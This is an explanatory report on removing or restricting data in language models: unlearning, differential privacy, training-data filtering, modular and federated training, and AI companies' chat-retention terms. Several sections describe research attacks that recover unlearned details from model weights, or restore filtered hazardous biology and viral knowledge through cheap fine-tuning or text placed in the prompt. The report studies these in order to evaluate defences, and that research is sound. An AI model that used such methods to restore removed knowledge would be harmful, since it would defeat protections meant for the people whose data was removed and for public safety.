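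Sharded training reduces the retraining needed to delete data by dividing the dataset in advance. Suppose a developer splits its dataset into 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete a document, it retrains only the model that used it. This guarantees removal as fully as retraining everything would, but each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is likely to make the combined system worse. If one person's writing is spread over all 20 parts, the developer has to retrain all 20 models to delete it. The developer also can't apply the method to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way.

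Most research on machine unlearning uses approximate methods, which adjust the weights of the trained model. A typical method trains the model to do worse on the data it should forget while keeping its answers to other questions stable. This takes far less computation than retraining the model without that data, but the developer has to test whether the information is gone.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran such a test with 400 invented people. They taught two open-weight models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, each person's birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of these details and tried to recover the unlearned details with access to the models' internal workings.

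After one unlearning method, the DeepSeek model answered questions about the chosen postcodes with nonsense, so by an ordinary test it had forgotten them completely. The researchers still recovered about 97% of the postcode information. Another method, which taught the model to decline to answer, scored 82% for forgetting birth years, but only 3% when the researchers examined the model's internals. They recovered nothing from a model they had trained without the chosen details, which confirms that the information came from the weights and not from lucky guesses.

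The postcode figure is based on only five people, and the researchers had made the model memorise every answer perfectly, so real personal data might be harder to recover. A member of the public using a chatbot wouldn't normally have the access the researchers had, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a private one would. One of the five methods resisted recovery better than the others, though traces remained. Hu and colleagues found that the settings that hid the information best generally did the most damage to the rest of the model.

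Other researchers test unlearning by training the model again on a little of the removed material. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this consistently brings back much of the rest. Such tests need a comparison with a model that never had the data, because any model can learn a fact it has just seen. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes that comparison. Its new method slowed the return of the removed knowledge more than common alternatives did, but less than retraining without the data.

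Standard tests of unlearning can miss both incomplete removal and damage to other knowledge. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) tested three families of models and found that seven common measures often overestimated success, because models that failed questions about the exact deleted text could still answer questions about closely related material. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found that unlearning had also damaged neighbouring knowledge that the developer meant to keep.

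*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from using the word for both *removal*, where the data no longer influences the weights, and *suppression*, where the model or a filter around it no longer produces certain outputs. Most methods that developers call unlearning suppress outputs.

Removing a person's data from a model doesn't guarantee that the model won't output it, and blocking the output doesn't remove the data. If a developer adds a filter that blocks a woman's phone number, the number may still be in the weights, and anyone who runs the model without the filter may be able to extract it. If the developer instead retrains the model without any page about her, it might still produce her number by chance, or infer her likely health problems from data about similar people when a user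 describes her. Bogen and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't by itself guarantee legal compliance.

Approximate unlearning shouldn't count as deletion under a retention schedule. It is closer to the English practice of making expired records inaccessible when an old system can't erase them. Unlearning is still worth doing, particularly if the developer keeps the weights private, but the developer should record the data as restricted, not destroyed.

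### Limiting what a model can learn from one item

Differential privacy is a precaution that a developer takes during training, before anyone has asked for deletion. It limits how much one unit of data, such as a record, can change the finished model. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single unit. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible finished models,

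$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same is true with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the limit. At zero, apart from δ, the unit makes no difference at all. At 2, the unit can make any outcome at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance for cases that exceed this limit.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain passage was in the training data. With an epsilon of 2, and ignoring the tiny delta, nothing the attacker learns from the model can justify raising that estimate above about 7%. This limit holds for any attack, including those not yet invented, so it is a much stronger assurance than a failed extraction test.

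Google researchers used this method to train VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion weights. The training program capped how much each piece of text could influence each update, then added random noise (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Each update combined about 518,000 pieces, so that the noise would hide the influence of any single piece but not the patterns the pieces shared. The model has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion.

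The team tested about a million passages from the training data, giving the model 50 tokens of each and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they allowed for small differences in wording. Every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some text, although newer versions had memorised less.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words, rather than a whole document or all of one person's data. A 3,000-word blog post fills about four sequences. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each repetition separately.

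The general rule is to multiply epsilon by the number of units. If a woman's writing appears in ten sequences, her epsilon rises from 2 to 20, and the factor in the formula rises from about 7 to $e^{20}$, about 485 million. An attacker who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that her writing was in the data could in principle become almost certain of it. Delta also grows, to roughly one in 120.

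VaultGemma may not reveal her writing, because the calculation gives only an upper limit on the leak. The real leak could be far smaller, as the extraction test suggests. But at a factor of 485 million, the mathematical guarantee gives her no useful protection, and she has to rely on tests that might miss something. Even a single short page that the developers sampled seven times has an epsilon of 14 and a factor of about 1.2 million.

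Differential privacy also makes models less capable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues say that VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that it is also less factually accurate than Gemma 3, with an average score of 39.5% against 50.4% on a set of science topics. Private training probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training method. Still, the steep drop on TriviaQA makes sense, because the training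 program handles a fact that appears in only a few places much like a private detail.

Differential privacy wouldn't remove hazardous knowledge that appears in many documents, because it preserves what a large number of sequences have in common, whether English grammar or a well-known method for making a poison.

A hospital could extend the guarantee to whole patients fairly easily, because its records already carry a code linking everything about one person. The training program could treat each patient's full history as one unit, though it would need more noise or more patients to keep the same epsilon. A chatbot company could do something similar because it stores conversations by user account. A developer training on web pages would first have to work out which pages were by or about the same person, which would create a far more revealing database than the one it started with.

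## Experiments on keeping data out of a model or separable within it

Removing data from a finished model is either expensive or unreliable, so some developers act earlier. They can filter the data out before training, which is like refusing a request for patient records. Or they can confine what the model learns from the data to a component they can switch off, which is closer to approving records for a single use. Both methods work fairly well in experiments. But anyone who has a filtered model's weights and a copy of the removed data can add the missing knowledge, in some tests for less than $100.

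### How developers build and test a filter

A hospital usually knows which of its records are sensitive, because a psychiatric note comes from a psychiatric clinic. Web pages aren't labelled by source in this way, so a developer needs software to sort them. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which flags documents containing certain terms. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, can also use context. It gives each document a score, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold.

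Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents describe dangerous laboratory methods. A filter flags 2,000 documents, including 950 of the dangerous ones. Its *recall*, the share of dangerous documents it catches, is 95%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged documents that really are dangerous, is 47.5%. It has missed 50 documents and raised 1,050 false alarms. A lower threshold would reduce the misses and increase the false alarms. Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score:

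$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This filter has an F1 score of 0.63 out of 1. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which suits few real cases, because failing to remove a weapons recipe is much worse than mistakenly removing a page of a chemistry textbook.

A good F1 score can also mislead if the test documents are unrealistic. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. The team had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. On these, a large model with written instructions scored 0.96 and a smaller, specially trained classifier scored 0.94. But when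 the team filtered real documents with both in sequence, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons-related questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

The smaller classifier worked better alone. It reduced accuracy on those questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on other tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Comparing models trained with and without the filter gives much better evidence than the filter's own score, but the developer has to train a model twice.

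Removing whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, as a records officer might black out lines in a file before releasing it. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but not of more distant subjects. But medicine is a large field with a distinctive vocabulary, so these figures may not apply to a small set of dangerous facts.

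Developers also have a commercial reason to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that, with enough computing power, training on everything may produce a better model than training on filtered data. The paper is about filtering for quality, not for safety or permission, but a developer persuaded by it would want to keep as much data as possible.

### Removing hazardous biology from text

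In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering on a larger scale. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology, which can help people develop either vaccines or weapons.

The filter had two stages. The first was a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. Any document containing at least two of the terms went to the second stage, a classifier. In a test on papers and web pages, the blocklist had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%.

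For the models it studied most closely, the team used only the blocklist to filter data for the main stage of training. This removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 34.5 million, most of which were probably harmless. In a separate version, the team removed only documents that the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not, which made up 0.94% of the total. Even using both filtering stages throughout added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

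The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on each test.

| Model | Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | Hazard-related biology, no options shown | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The filtered models fell to about chance when they couldn't see the answer options. They did better on the multiple-choice test, probably because some answers can be guessed from the options. In the original version of that test, always choosing the longest option scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain. The tests also measure scientific knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make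 one.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on hazard-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models given safeguards after training. They also did not regain the knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly disabled one of the post-training safeguards. Many organisations adapt models to their own documents and could disable such a safeguard without intending to.

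An attacker could still afford 10,000 steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, that the computing needed to reverse the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data would be a bigger obstacle, because the hazard-related papers and questions cost over $200,000 to create.

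Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, largely prevented this. But no safeguard or combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

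This weakness could be useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a library of dual-use documents that only trusted users can search. This is perhaps the closest arrangement in these experiments to a hospital's access tiers. The sensitive documents stay in separate files, so the company can log each request, change who has access and delete a document on a fixed date without retraining the model.

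It is less clear how well filtering would protect individuals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise facts that appear in few documents, and most private details fit that description. But a single missed page can reveal someone's diagnosis, whereas a model may learn little virology from the 2% of papers that a filter misses. A developer filtering for privacy would therefore need much higher recall or additional protections, such as differential privacy.

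### Protein models trained without viruses

Biological sequence models learn from strings of DNA or protein. They can help scientists design medicines, but they might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers often publish the weights of these models, so they can't rely on controlling who uses them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, from its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also excluded many viral proteins.

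According to Maiwald and colleagues, other researchers have improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the genomes that were filtered out of its training data. But without an unfiltered version to compare against, those researchers couldn't tell how much of the lost ability they had recovered.

To make that comparison, Maiwald and colleagues trained versions of another protein model, ESM-2, on filtered and unfiltered data, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

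In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The score is a correlation with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Removing viral proteins from the training data reduced the largest model's average score on viruses by 0.124 and barely changed its score on other proteins. The smallest models showed no significant effect on this test. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering had more effect on larger models, mainly because larger unfiltered models gain more from the restricted data.

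The drop in score varied widely between virus families. It was 0.342 for retroviruses, which include HIV, but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer who reported only the average would overstate how well the filter protects against misuse of influenza data.

The protection also didn't last. When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, the models recovered almost all the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, took $47 to $79 of computing time. That excludes the cost of finding the sequences, but most are in public databases. The computing cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

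How long exclusion lasts therefore depends on who can obtain the excluded data. If a developer leaves a hospital's records out of a model and the hospital keeps them secure, outsiders can't fine-tune the model on them. Leaving out a blog post achieves less if the page is still in Common Crawl. Maiwald and colleagues found that narrow filters mainly affected the virus families they removed, so the models hadn't simply learned about those families from related ones. This is one encouraging sign for proposals to restrict the most dangerous sequences at source.

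### Modules that can be left out

Filtering training data applies the same choice to every user. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose operator can choose which datasets to use each time it runs. The Allen Institute for AI, which also built Olmo 3, developed it.

The process starts with a model trained on public data. Each data owner adds a new module to a copy of this model and trains that module on its own documents, while the public part stays frozen. All the modules therefore learn to work with the same base, and the owners never need to exchange data. The project then combines the modules into one model, in which a router selects the modules that process each token, using a short numerical description of each module's subject. The operator can withdraw a dataset by removing its module and the module's description, without retraining.

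The full version has a public module and seven others trained on data that stands in for restricted collections, such as news, academic papers and Reddit posts. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | Public module only | All eight modules |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Computer code | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 55.9 | 60.4 |

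The average rose by about 24%, less than the 41% improvement claimed in the paper's abstract but still substantial. Much of the gain came from mathematics and code, where the public model was very weak. When the team removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

FlexOlmo also lost little performance by training its modules separately. In a smaller comparison with four modules, it averaged 47.8. A conventional model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

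FlexOlmo works like a data use agreement with an end date. If a newspaper licenses its archive for two years, the developer can remove the module trained on it when the licence expires. Removing the module is much closer to deletion than machine unlearning is, because the rest of the model never trained on the archive. However, in an optional step, the team adjusts the router using public documents chosen because they resemble the restricted ones, and this choice could leave a faint trace of the restricted data.

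A module protects a dataset only as a whole, so if one journalist withdraws permission, the newspaper has to retrain its module or remove everyone's articles. Removing the module also won't remove passages that other websites copied, if those copies are in the public data. While the module is in use, it can reveal text it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave three models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many each model continued almost exactly. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, 1.6% for a model trained on the mathematics data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module. They recommend that owners of private data train their modules with differential privacy.

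*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system for a single developer that holds all the data and wants to give users different levels of access. The method, GRAM, adds small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A vetted virologist could use the model with the virology module switched on, while the public would use it with every module off.

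Experiments compared GRAM with training a separate filtered model for each type of user. A small test on children's stories scored each model by how much ordinary training would be needed to match its performance on a topic. On topics that were switched on, GRAM matched 95% of the full amount of training and the separately filtered models matched 96%. GRAM's results were also close to those of filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights. To serve five types of user, GRAM needed one training run and filtering needed five. GRAM was more effective than filtering when some restricted documents had no label, which would be common in web data.

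But GRAM doesn't keep restricted data out of the model's shared core. In the experiment with virology and the other real subjects, each batch of restricted text had a 50% chance of also updating the core. This helps the core and the modules work together, but switching off the virology module doesn't remove everything the model learned from virology papers. GRAM therefore provides tiered access to abilities, but it wouldn't satisfy a contract requiring the developer to destroy all copies and derivatives of a dataset. Removing a FlexOlmo module comes much closer. Roland and colleagues also tested recovery with about 0.5 million tokens of fine-tuning, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used.

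Other researchers control access without dividing up the main model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes models trained to use certain knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret password, and AdapterSwap, which loads small add-ons according to the user's permissions. Passwords are convenient, but the restricted knowledge stays in the weights, where someone could extract it. Add-ons avoid this only if the developer withholds them from unauthorised users, which conflicts with the purpose of publishing a model openly. FlexOlmo and GRAM have the same problem, because if a developer publishes every module, anyone who downloads the model can switch them all on.

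### Training at each hospital

In federated training, several organisations train a model together while each keeps its own records. As in a secure data environment, the computation goes to the data, but trained weights repeatedly leave each site.

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three health systems in Chicago and Boston. Their model has 76.9 million weights and, like Comet, learns by predicting the next event in a patient's record. Each site trained a copy on part of its data and sent the weights to a central server. The server calculated a weighted average and sent it back as the starting point for the next round. Most of the improvement came within five to ten rounds.

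The team used the models' summaries of each patient's first 24 hours to predict 12 later outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. The best federated methods performed nearly as well as a model trained on all the records together, but pooling the records brought only a small benefit. In the longest training runs, models trained and tested at the same site had an average AUC of 0.810, and pooling all three datasets raised it to 0.816. Federated training helped most at sites with little data, and local models became competitive once they had about 3,000 training examples.

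This result matters for the minimum necessary rule. A small hospital may have a good reason to join a federation, but a large one might get nearly the same predictions from its own records without sending anything out. The large hospital should have to show what it would gain by joining before its patients bear any extra risk.

The privacy risk comes mainly from the weights that leave each site. Shi and colleagues note that this communication leaves federated systems open to privacy attacks. Over ten rounds of training, each hospital exports its weights ten times, and the risk is probably greater with doctors' notes than with coded records.

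Some information also crossed between sites before training began. Burkhart and colleagues used the Boston hospital's records to create the model's vocabulary of 1,344 tokens and to set the boundaries between high and low test results, then applied both at the other sites. These are summary statistics and reveal little about any one patient, but a strict output check would still have to cover them.

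Federated training also doesn't make deletion easier. If a hospital leaves after the final round, its records stay on its own computers, but their influence remains in the averaged weights. A hospital's FlexOlmo module could still be removed at that point, so separate modules would probably be better for a group of hospitals that expects members to leave.

### Data that only one model can use

Purpose limitation usually depends on the recipient keeping a promise. In *Catch-Only-One*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to build part of the restriction into the data by recoding an image so that only one authorised model can process it.

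The first layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a table of weights, $W$. Some changes to the input make almost no difference to the result. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is one of these changes, then

$$W(x + \delta) = Wx + W\delta \approx Wx$$

The data owner finds changes to an image that the authorised model barely responds to, then adds a large random one to the image. Other models have different weights, so the same change disrupts their calculations. In one test, the authorised model's accuracy at classifying images went from 80.3% to 80.2%, while other models fell to about 0.1%, roughly the level of guessing. They stayed near that level even when the researchers retrained them on recoded images.

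A hospital could use this method to send scans to one approved diagnostic model, so that anyone who intercepted them would find it hard to analyse them with a different model. At present it protects only inputs to a finished model, not training data, and Wang and colleagues tested it on image models and models that combine images with text. The data owner needs access to the authorised model's internal workings, which a commercial developer may refuse to give. People can't read the recoded images, so a doctor would still need the original. The recoding isn't encryption, and the case for its security depends partly on which attacks the researchers thought to try.

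Even a perfect version would restrict only which model can use the scan, so the model's operator could still use the result for purposes such as setting insurance premiums.

### Synthetic data and distillation

These methods control the original data or the parts of a model trained on it, but not what happens to the model's outputs. Developers often train models on synthetic data, meaning text or records generated by another model. In distillation, they train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model.

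Suppose a vetted researcher uses GRAM with its virology module to generate 10,000 detailed answers, then trains an ordinary model on them. The new model can learn virology without being trained on any of the restricted papers, and switching off the original module later would not affect the new model. Similarly, a group of hospitals could generate artificial patient histories from a federated model and share them, even though no real record left its site.

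A filter might catch some synthetic text, but its wording and format may differ from the original's. O'Brien and colleagues' examples of hazardous text were nearly all scientific papers, so they used a language model to rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles, and trained their classifier on those versions too. That should help the classifier recognize documents on the same subject in a new form. It wouldn't help a developer enforce a restriction based on where the information came from, because a synthetic explanation based on a licensed textbook may look like any other explanation.

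In another experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, expecting that training on the rewrites would make a filtered model harder to retrain. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazard-related questions. The researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with biological language to guess better, not that they had learned the correct facts. The result is therefore weak evidence that synthetic data leaks knowledge, but it shows that training on rewrites can undo some of a filter's measured effect.

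Distillation can also keep knowledge out of a model. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues, who applied machine unlearning to one model, the teacher, and then trained a new model, the student, on its outputs. The student performed like a model trained only on harmless data. Unlearning had stopped the teacher from showing the knowledge in its outputs, and the student learned mainly from those outputs. A teacher that freely uses restricted data in its answers should pass that knowledge on, though this experiment doesn't measure how much the student would learn.

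Developers could limit this kind of leakage by labelling each synthetic document with the modules and datasets that contributed to it, and applying their restrictions to the document. This would treat a model's outputs, as well as the model itself, as data derivatives. It would work only while the outputs stayed with organisations that kept the labels attached, because a user could copy a chatbot's answer and publish it without its label.

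## What AI developers are observed to collect, disclose and keep

Developers can use filters and removable modules to restrict data, but the published terms of the largest companies rely mainly on settings, time limits and promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta write these terms themselves and can change them, as Anthropic and Meta did in 2025. Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, and Meta brought conversations with its AI products under its general privacy policy.

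The terms are good evidence of what the companies have promised and weaker evidence of what they do. Outsiders rarely learn whether a company has kept a promise about data unless a court or regulator makes it disclose its records.

### Consumer conversations

A man who describes his recent stroke to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has already had to decide whether the company can train on his chats. Anthropic (2025) asked existing users in a pop-up window, and after 8 October 2025 they had to answer before they could continue. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user allows training. If he refuses, Anthropic sets no fixed period, but it erases a chat from its systems within 30 days of his deleting it.

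OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for erasure within 30 days. Opting out of training doesn't appear to shorten the time OpenAI keeps a chat.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes a setting, Keep activity, that affects both training and retention. While it is on, Google can use a user's chats to improve its models, and it deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks another period. If the user turns it off and sends no feedback, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them.

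Meta's terms are the least specific. Its *Privacy Policy*, in force since December 2025, lists conversations with its AI among the data it uses to develop that AI, and Meta decides how long to keep information "on a case-by-case basis". In November 2025 PolitiFact reported that people who used Meta's chatbot could not opt out of training. Users of Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, can opt out. Fried (2026), in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy*, found that Muse allows training by default and that some of its protections don't cover people who reach Meta's AI through Facebook or Instagram.

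| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on consumer chats | User has to choose | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while Keep activity is on | Yes, but Muse users can opt out |
| Retention with training allowed | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Until the user deletes the chat | 18 months by default; options of 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No stated period |
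| Retention without training | No fixed period | Until the user deletes the chat | 72 hours | No stated period |
| Business data | No training by default; API data normally erased within 30 days | No training by default; API logs normally erased within 30 days | Employer or school controls retention | No training on content sent through outside cloud platforms |
| What can survive deletion | Effects on models already trained or in training | Chats already de-identified and separated from the account; files saved separately | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to 3 years | Unclear |

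(An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to a model.)

The exceptions in the last row matter more than the standard retention periods. Google's staff and contractors read a sample of chats to judge the quality of the answers. Google separates these chats from the user's account before passing them to contractors, but keeps them for up to three years even if he deletes his history. If the sample includes what he wrote about the stroke, setting his chats to delete automatically after three months won't remove it.

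Feedback can also extend retention. If a user has turned off Keep activity and then reports a bad answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats with the report and may keep them for up to three years. The user may not expect a complaint about one answer to affect the rest of the day's chats. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise doesn't apply to chats that it has de-identified and separated from the account. Removing the account name does little to disguise this man if he has typed the date of his stroke, the name of his hospital and his occupation. The company may also be unable to find a copy when he asks for deletion, because nothing connects it to his account. Pseudonymising the chats instead would keep them traceable, but with the privacy risk that health researchers already face.

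Anthropic is unusually clear about the limits of deletion. If a user deletes a chat or turns training off, the company leaves the chat out of future training but doesn't remove it from training runs already in progress or from finished models. Some kind of end date applies to every stored file but not to the model weights.

In the terms for Meta AI's older apps, Meta tells people who delete their chats that they will no longer see them in their history, but not when, or whether, it erases its own copy. Meta said in 2024 that it wouldn't use deleted conversations for future training, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), but it could stick to that without erasing them.

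### Purposes, products and other people's data

Google's purposes for Gemini data are far broader than the single project that NIH approves for a genomic researcher. They include providing, maintaining and improving its services and developing new ones, which Google says covers the AI models behind those services. "Developing new services" could probably cover almost any training run.

The companies apply stricter limits to some uses. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read chats for four reasons: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support, handling legal matters and improving models (unless the user has opted out). It logs all access. This resembles a hospital's access rules, although OpenAI both sets the permitted reasons and checks its own compliance with them.

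Limits also vary between products from the same company. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, described how Facebook's policy changed in December 2025 to let Meta use conversations with its AI to personalise advertising. Meta (2026) promises that Muse doesn't share conversations with Meta's advertising systems. The man's stroke could therefore affect the advertisements he sees if he mentions it to the chatbot in Instagram but, according to Meta, not if he mentions it to Muse.

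Business customers generally get the strictest data protections. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* rules out training on their data by default, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows customers to negotiate zero retention. OpenAI excludes its business, education and healthcare workspaces from training unless the customer chooses to share data. Google says an employer or school may control Gemini's retention period, which the employee may not be able to see. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Meta doesn't receive the content that customers process with its models on outside cloud platforms.

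Those terms protect the contract's signer, who isn't always the person the data describes. A customer who messages a shop may get a reply written by Meta's AI, and Meta may use the messages to improve its AI. The shop chose the service, and the customer may learn about it only from a label on the reply.

Personal assistants make it more common for AI developers to collect health information about people who don't use their products. Meta advertises that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before inviting them to a dinner party. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that internal instructions have the assistant map users' contacts, including people who don't use Muse. If a user mentions that a friend has coeliac disease, the user can tell Muse to forget it or opt out of training, but the friend can do neither and probably doesn't know the entry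 exists.

### Longer retention for safety

Anthropic keeps chats longer if its automated systems flag them as breaking its usage policy. It keeps the text for up to two years and the systems' safety scores for up to seven. This is reasonable because someone planning an attack may spread requests over several months, and investigators would need the earlier ones. But the systems also make mistakes, so a nurse's question about fatal drug doses could be flagged and kept longer than other users' chats.

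Anthropic appears to have gone further with its most capable models. In the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, started by lebovic, a commenter quotes the company's support site as requiring 30-day retention for all traffic on "Mythos-class models", including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic promises not to train on this data, to use it only for safety, and to log human access to it. If the quotation is accurate, a hospital with a zero-retention agreement would have to give up that agreement to use those models.

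### Separate storage for health records

Chatbot features for medical records are the closest thing inside an AI company to a hospital's access tiers. *The Health AI Agent Rush* (Christakis, 2026), by a law professor at Grenoble, compares five that American companies launched between January and March 2026. Users can connect their medical records, and in most cases data from fitness trackers and other apps, so the chatbot can explain a test result in light of their history.

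Christakis checked the companies' public materials on 22 March against six protections: no training, no advertising, separate memory, strict retention limits, minimal human access, and encryption that prevents the provider from reading the data. The table covers the first five.

| Product | Training | Advertising | Separate memory | Retention limit | Human access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Promises none | None in the health space | Yes | Not specified | Limited staff, for safety |
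| Claude for Healthcare | Promises none | None anywhere in Claude | Not documented | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft Copilot Health | Promises none | Not addressed | Separate data, but memory unclear | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amazon Health AI | Uses "abstracted patterns" | May recommend Amazon health products | Unclear | Not specified | Strict controls, without details |
| Perplexity Health | Promises none | Not addressed | Yes | Queries raw records when needed, without storing them permanently | Not specified |

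None of the five had the sixth protection. All encrypt the data against outsiders, but the provider can still read it.

According to Christakis's summary, all five products come with a promise not to train on health data, but the comparison itself doesn't fully support this. Amazon trains on patterns from patients' questions after removing directly identifying information. If many patients ask about the same drug interaction, for example, Amazon may use the pattern to improve later answers. This is probably less risky than training on full conversations, but it is still training. The other promises may also be narrower than they sound, because a company can avoid training its main models on health data and still use the data to analyse or improve the product.

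The missing limits are surprising because hospitals, research funders and even the same companies' ordinary chat services publish some retention periods. Christakis could assess only what the companies had made public. Some may have had internal limits, and the companies may have added protections since March.

Two features resemble established health-data rules. Claude requests only the categories of a medical record relevant to the question, much like the American "minimum necessary" rule. Perplexity leaves the raw records where they are and consults them when needed, so it has less to delete when the user disconnects.

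The main weakness of these tiers is that the protection depends on where someone types. OpenAI reports that about 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. ChatGPT suggests moving to the health space when a user starts a medical conversation, but the ordinary terms apply if the user ignores the suggestion. Claude had no separate health space. Christakis argues that companies should first protect the conversations people already have, and offer connections to medical records as an extra. That order makes sense, since a man describing his stroke reveals much of the same information whether or not he connects his hospital record. But software would then have to recognise sensitive conversations, and it would miss some and wrongly flag others, as a training-data filter does.

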